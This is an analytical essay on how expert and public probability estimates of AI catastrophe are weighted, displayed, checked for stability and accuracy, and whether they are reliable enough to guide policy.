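Suppose 70% of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% put it at 40%. A headcount counts every expert once, so the mean is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%

If each camp gets equal weight, it is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

With each person counted equally, the median is 1%, and it would stay there until the more worried camp grew to half of the total, when it would jump to 40%. For the same two opinions, the geometric mean of odds is 3.4% if each person counts equally and 7.6% if each camp does.

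The result of weighting camps equally also depends on how many camps an analyst draws. If the less worried majority is split into two camps that both say 1%, perhaps because one doubts that advanced AI will arrive and the other trusts engineers to control it, the mean falls from 20.5% to 14%. Splitting the worried minority instead raises the mean to 27%. Polis's group-informed consensus has the same weakness, since it also weights groups equally regardless of size.

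Some panels give camps equal weight by recruiting the same number of people from each. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for its eight-week debate, and their final medians were 0.12% and 20%. The average of the two medians is about 10%, but with twice as many skeptics and the same medians, an average weighted by headcount would be less than 7%. Weighting the 2022 tournament by headcount would also make the result depend on recruitment, because the tournament included about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts.

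Giving a minority half of the weight can draw criticism for false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. A debate with one speaker from each side, or a board with similar numbers of famous optimists and pessimists, can make people think that experts are evenly divided when the real split is 70 to 30.

Defenders of equal weight can reply that a headcount reflects only who was invited. The median was 5% among authors at technical AI venues and 25% among guests at the Summit on Existential Security, so inviting more people from one community changes the size of each camp. Pollsters use post-stratification to correct such imbalances in samples of the public, but nobody knows the true size of each camp among AI experts. A headcount can also count the same evidence many times, as when 70 people all rely on one argument.

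The reply shows that a headcount can be wrong, but it doesn't make a 50–50 split right. In the situation where Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct, each weight is the probability that the corresponding alternative is the true one. If w is the chance that the worried camp is right, the combined estimate is

w × 40% + (1 − w) × 1%

Weighting the camps by headcount makes w 30%, and weighting them equally makes it 50%, but neither a camp's size nor its existence shows how likely it is to be right. Someone who thinks the worried camp has a 10% chance of being right should arrive at 4.9%.

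Giving each camp equal space is most open to the charge of false balance when a claim is about what experts think. The right evidence for such a claim is a headcount of a well-defined group, and "experts are split" is misleading if 70% of that group are on one side. When a claim is about how large the risk is, readers have to judge the arguments. Equal space for each camp's reasons can help them do that, as long as the report also includes the size of each camp and who was invited.

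### Showing the whole distribution

A chart of all the answers shows a disagreement that a single figure hides, though some charts do this better than others. If 1,000 people answered in the 70–30 example, the main options would look like this.

| Display | What it would show | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 1% | Hardly anyone is worried |
| Mean alone | 12.7% | The typical expert says about 13% |
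| Mean with a 95% confidence band | 12.7%, with a band from 11.6% to 13.8% | Experts nearly agree |
| Range of the middle half of answers | 1% to 40% | Opinions are spread throughout the range |
| Share answering 10% or more | 30% | Those 30% are only slightly above 10% |
| Histogram | A tall bar at 1% and a shorter one at 40% | The bars show the size of the camps among all experts |

The published AI Impacts charts of predicted dates show a confidence band and a random selection of individual curves. Grace and colleagues explain that the band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers misunderstood the band. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

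Adamczewski prefers to shade the middle half of the curves. The middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a disagreement that the date alone does not show. For readers who want one sentence, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts consider this unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This shows that the forecast is a spread of dates, but not how much the experts disagree.

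A shaded band can still hide a gap in the middle of the answers by filling it in. When Adamczewski plotted histograms of the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, the answers formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The histograms for tasks never split so clearly, so whether experts appear to form two camps on timing depends partly on which question the survey asked.

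A histogram also needs a suitable scale. With bars ten percentage points wide, 0.1%, 1% and 5% all fall into the first bar, although the highest is fifty times the lowest. A scale based on odds separates them but cannot show an answer of exactly 0%. For a small panel, plotting one dot per person avoids choosing bar widths. If the organisers recruited groups separately, such as superforecasters and AI experts, giving each group its own row shows its members' opinions and how many people hold them.

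## How well the results hold up

The AI Impacts median of 5% could mislead readers if the question's wording or answer format produced a number that respondents don't believe, or if they believe it and are wrong. Comparing surveys and repeating questions can show whether a tool records what people think. Checking whether their opinions predict events accurately is harder, because nobody could score forecasts of human extinction after it happened. Researchers instead score predictions about nearer events, such as how soon AI will win a mathematics medal.

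### The extinction figures side by side

| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 authors at technical AI venues | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
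| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 guests | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| The Argument, 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | None reported | 27% of voters call it likely |

Differences between the questions can explain the gap between 5% and 3%. The AI Impacts question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it has no deadline, so one person could sincerely answer 5% to it and 3% to the tournament's question. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question over the same months, so the gap between them must come from differences between the people rather than from wording or time horizon.

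The summit guests' median was five times as high as the AI Impacts median, although the questions were similar. The summit's question had a 2100 deadline, which should have lowered the figure. But it didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. One guest wrote that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war.

A survey of the LEAP panel gives a rough idea of how much those other causes matter. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. At those rates, AI would account for about 17 or 7.5 percentage points of the summit's 25%. The higher figure probably fits the guests better, because their median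 date for AGI was 2033. It is still more than three times the AI researchers' 5%. The most likely reason for the difference is who was invited to the summit, although the guests also answered more than two years after the researchers.

The guests also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around.

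The 27% figure is the share of voters who consider extinction likely, not a probability of extinction. It shows only that the median voter doesn't consider extinction likely. A closer comparison would be with the share of AI researchers who gave extinction a probability above 50%, but voters may not take "likely" to mean above 50%.

### Asking the same people again

A single survey would mean little if people gave very different answers each time. The best evidence on whether answers are stable comes from the LEAP question about AI's impact on society, which the Forecasting Research Institute repeated after nine months. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast.

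That is a lenient test of stability, because one point on the scale separates credit cards (7) from electricity (8). The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them changed their top choice. Some had probably updated on nine months of AI progress, and others may have answered carelessly once. Asking again after two weeks would separate these explanations better, because there would be less news to react to. The question also wasn't about catastrophe, which people have less practice putting a number on.

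AI Impacts has asked similar groups of researchers the same questions over several years. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% whether respondents had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, and whether they were in universities or industry. So the survey gives a repeatable result for this population. However, the median can stay the same when opinions change, because it tends to land on round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by five percentage points while the median did not change.

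The anonymised AI Impacts data could also show how consistent each person's answers are. Nearly everyone who took the survey answered one question about extremely bad outcomes and another about extinction or disempowerment. Answers of 1% to the first and 40% to the second would be hard to reconcile, because most people would count extinction or disempowerment as extremely bad.

Organisers can also misreport what they asked. The institute originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. The institute later revised its wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

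The two quantities can differ a lot. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share the panellist expects is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

The most likely share is 5%. The same person could reasonably have entered 22% or 5%, or could have misread the question and entered 20%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many panellists probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. The institute maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. The post recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and asking separately about the panel's future opinion.

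### Answers given for effect

People may also misreport their views on purpose. In a resignation thread quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that executives soften their words for the press. This is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders can't check. It also concerns statements to journalists, whereas an anonymous questionnaire removes most of the pressure to sound sensible.

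Respondents can still be tempted to exaggerate in an anonymous survey. For example, a researcher who wants more money for safety work may know that the results will make headlines. In the AI Impacts survey, about 10% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If all of them believed the risk was 10% but wrote 50% to attract attention, the mean would rise by four points. The median would stay at 5% because these respondents were already above it. It would rise only if people who privately put the risk below 5% exaggerated, and they have the least reason to do so.

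Someone who considers the whole subject a distraction could also enter 0% as a protest, which would bias the results the other way. Researchers could measure some of this by telling a random half of respondents that their answers would appear under their names. The difference between the halves would show how much people adjust their answers for an audience, but not how much they exaggerate when anonymous.

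People answering public polls may also agree with anything alarming, whether or not they believe it. The October 2025 YouGov poll allows a small check. SmarterArticles reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that humans would lose control of AI, while 53% thought the same of the destruction of humanity. It makes sense that more people expected loss of control, since it could happen without destruction. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Their fears could still be sincere, because a product can be useful today and belong to a technology that is dangerous later.

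### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is lower for better forecasts. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the scores for these two forecasts are

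superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If AI had failed to reach gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both close to perfect. One surprise can therefore outweigh many correct forecasts that something almost certainly won't happen, and it takes a lot of questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

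Forecasters get the best average score over many questions by stating the probabilities they believe, so scoring discourages them from giving answers meant to make an impression. Scoring can't do this for questions about extinction.

### What the tournament got right and wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

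| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are not independent, because all the results depended on the same improvements in language models. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to get every question wrong.

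The forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. This helps to explain why the two groups did about equally well overall.

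Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two very simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the trend line. The choice of questions favored the simple methods, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

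### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median estimate as about 2054. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) reported the first such solution in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours on the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By December there were AI-assisted solutions to several of the prize problems, according to *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

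The LEAP panel was also too cautious, though less so. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Optimists on the panel often cited a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one. Pessimists tended to dismiss such announcements and argued that the problems required new concepts that current kinds of AI couldn't produce.

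Some of the low estimates were based on the prize's rules rather than AI's abilities. Several panellists considered success by 2027 almost impossible because the rules require a wait of at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the prize. But the question was about solving a problem, so their estimates may be wrong even if they were right about the date of the first payment.

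AI has also reached, or nearly reached, other levels well before the dates in LEAP forecasts:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
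| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. One model set the record by solving five of them. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three, so AI as a whole had advanced less than the scores suggested.

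Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting, their own specialty. In a LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date for AI beating them on a standard forecasting test was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI had probably matched them by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

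Todd, a LEAP panellist, concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for two benchmarks were about right and two more were fairly close. Only the forecast for a hacking test was far too low, by 20 percentage points. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

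Forecasters have therefore erred mostly about what AI can do on tests and hard problems. So far, they have been more accurate about how fast the rest of the economy responds. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both, and on many other things.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating danger?

The probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date depends on how likely sufficiently powerful AI is to exist by then, and on how likely a catastrophe is once it does. The forecasts checked for accuracy so far are mostly about the speed of AI progress, so they offer little direct evidence on whether people could control such systems.

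The LEAP scenarios show how much a correction to the speed might matter. With the experts' medians for 2100, 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.6%. If the recent results persuade someone to raise the 20% to 60%, it becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

Tripling the chance of rapid progress less than doubles the risk. The estimates of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would change even less in percentage points, since their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

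The LEAP panellists' written reasons suggest that the two questions are connected. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Underestimating progress could also reflect a more general mistake. Many skeptics of AI risk assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would lead them to give low forecasts of both progress and catastrophe. An observer who began with equal confidence in the experts' and superforecasters' views of AI could use the tournament's results to update. If all four AI outcomes were really one event, to which experts gave 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, confidence in the experts should rise from 50% to about 72%. If the four were independent, it should rise to over 98%. They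 were closely related, so the lower figure is nearer the truth. The climate results also count against simply trusting whoever expects faster change.

The institute tested whether participants who answered near-term questions more accurately gave different estimates of long-term risk. It divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

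Short-range forecasting skill may be unrelated to skill at judging existential risk, or the test could easily have missed a real connection, because participants were similarly accurate and 38 questions on mixed subjects may be too few to separate them reliably. More tournament questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

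### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that governments should not rely on these figures. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate to reasonable people who doubt it.
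2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a theory of how the event comes about, or with personal judgment that has earned trust.
3. Past cases don't help, because nothing that has already happened is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. Theory doesn't help either. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observation, but no comparable model exists for AI.
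5. Forecasters haven't earned trust on this kind of question, because a good record on ordinary events doesn't show skill at estimating rare, unprecedented ones.

They conclude that policymakers should choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

The third premise is stronger than it may appear. Both sides in the institute's eight-week debate appealed to past cases, but they chose different ones, and no record of outcomes shows which comparison is better.

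The tournament supports the fifth premise, since short-range accuracy didn't predict any particular view of long-term risk. The Brier score is another reason for doubt because it barely separates very small probabilities, so someone could have an excellent record and still greatly overestimate tiny risks.

Katja Grace answers this type of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace accepts that the researchers' forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because decisions to rush or regulate a technology both depend on guesses about its benefits and harms. Grace would prefer trustworthy models where they exist, but argues that without them, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

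This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral. A government that does nothing because it considers the numbers too uncertain is acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore. Governments are already making decisions despite this uncertainty. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, when the highest expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe were still many times the lowest.

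The reply is weaker against the first premise, which is about what a government owes the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that every policy involves a guess and still hold that coercion needs a better justification than restraint. Whether that is right depends partly on who bears the risk, because people who never agreed to the development of dangerous AI could demand a justification too. The tournament showed that many guesses are better than one for near-term questions, where the median beat most individuals, but nobody can show this for extinction.

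Grace's other argument is that the surveys refute the old assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. This depends on respondents having answered honestly, even if their predictions were wrong, so the failed forecasts about mathematics don't weaken it. The argument supports investigating the danger seriously, but not acting on the exact percentages.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the policy. The medians in the comparison table range from 0.38% to 25%. A cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, might be worth its cost even if the risk is only 0.38%, in which case officials wouldn't need to decide whose estimate is right. If a ban on more powerful AI is justified only if the risk exceeds 10%, the summit guests' median would justify it, but the medians of the conference authors and both tournament groups would not.
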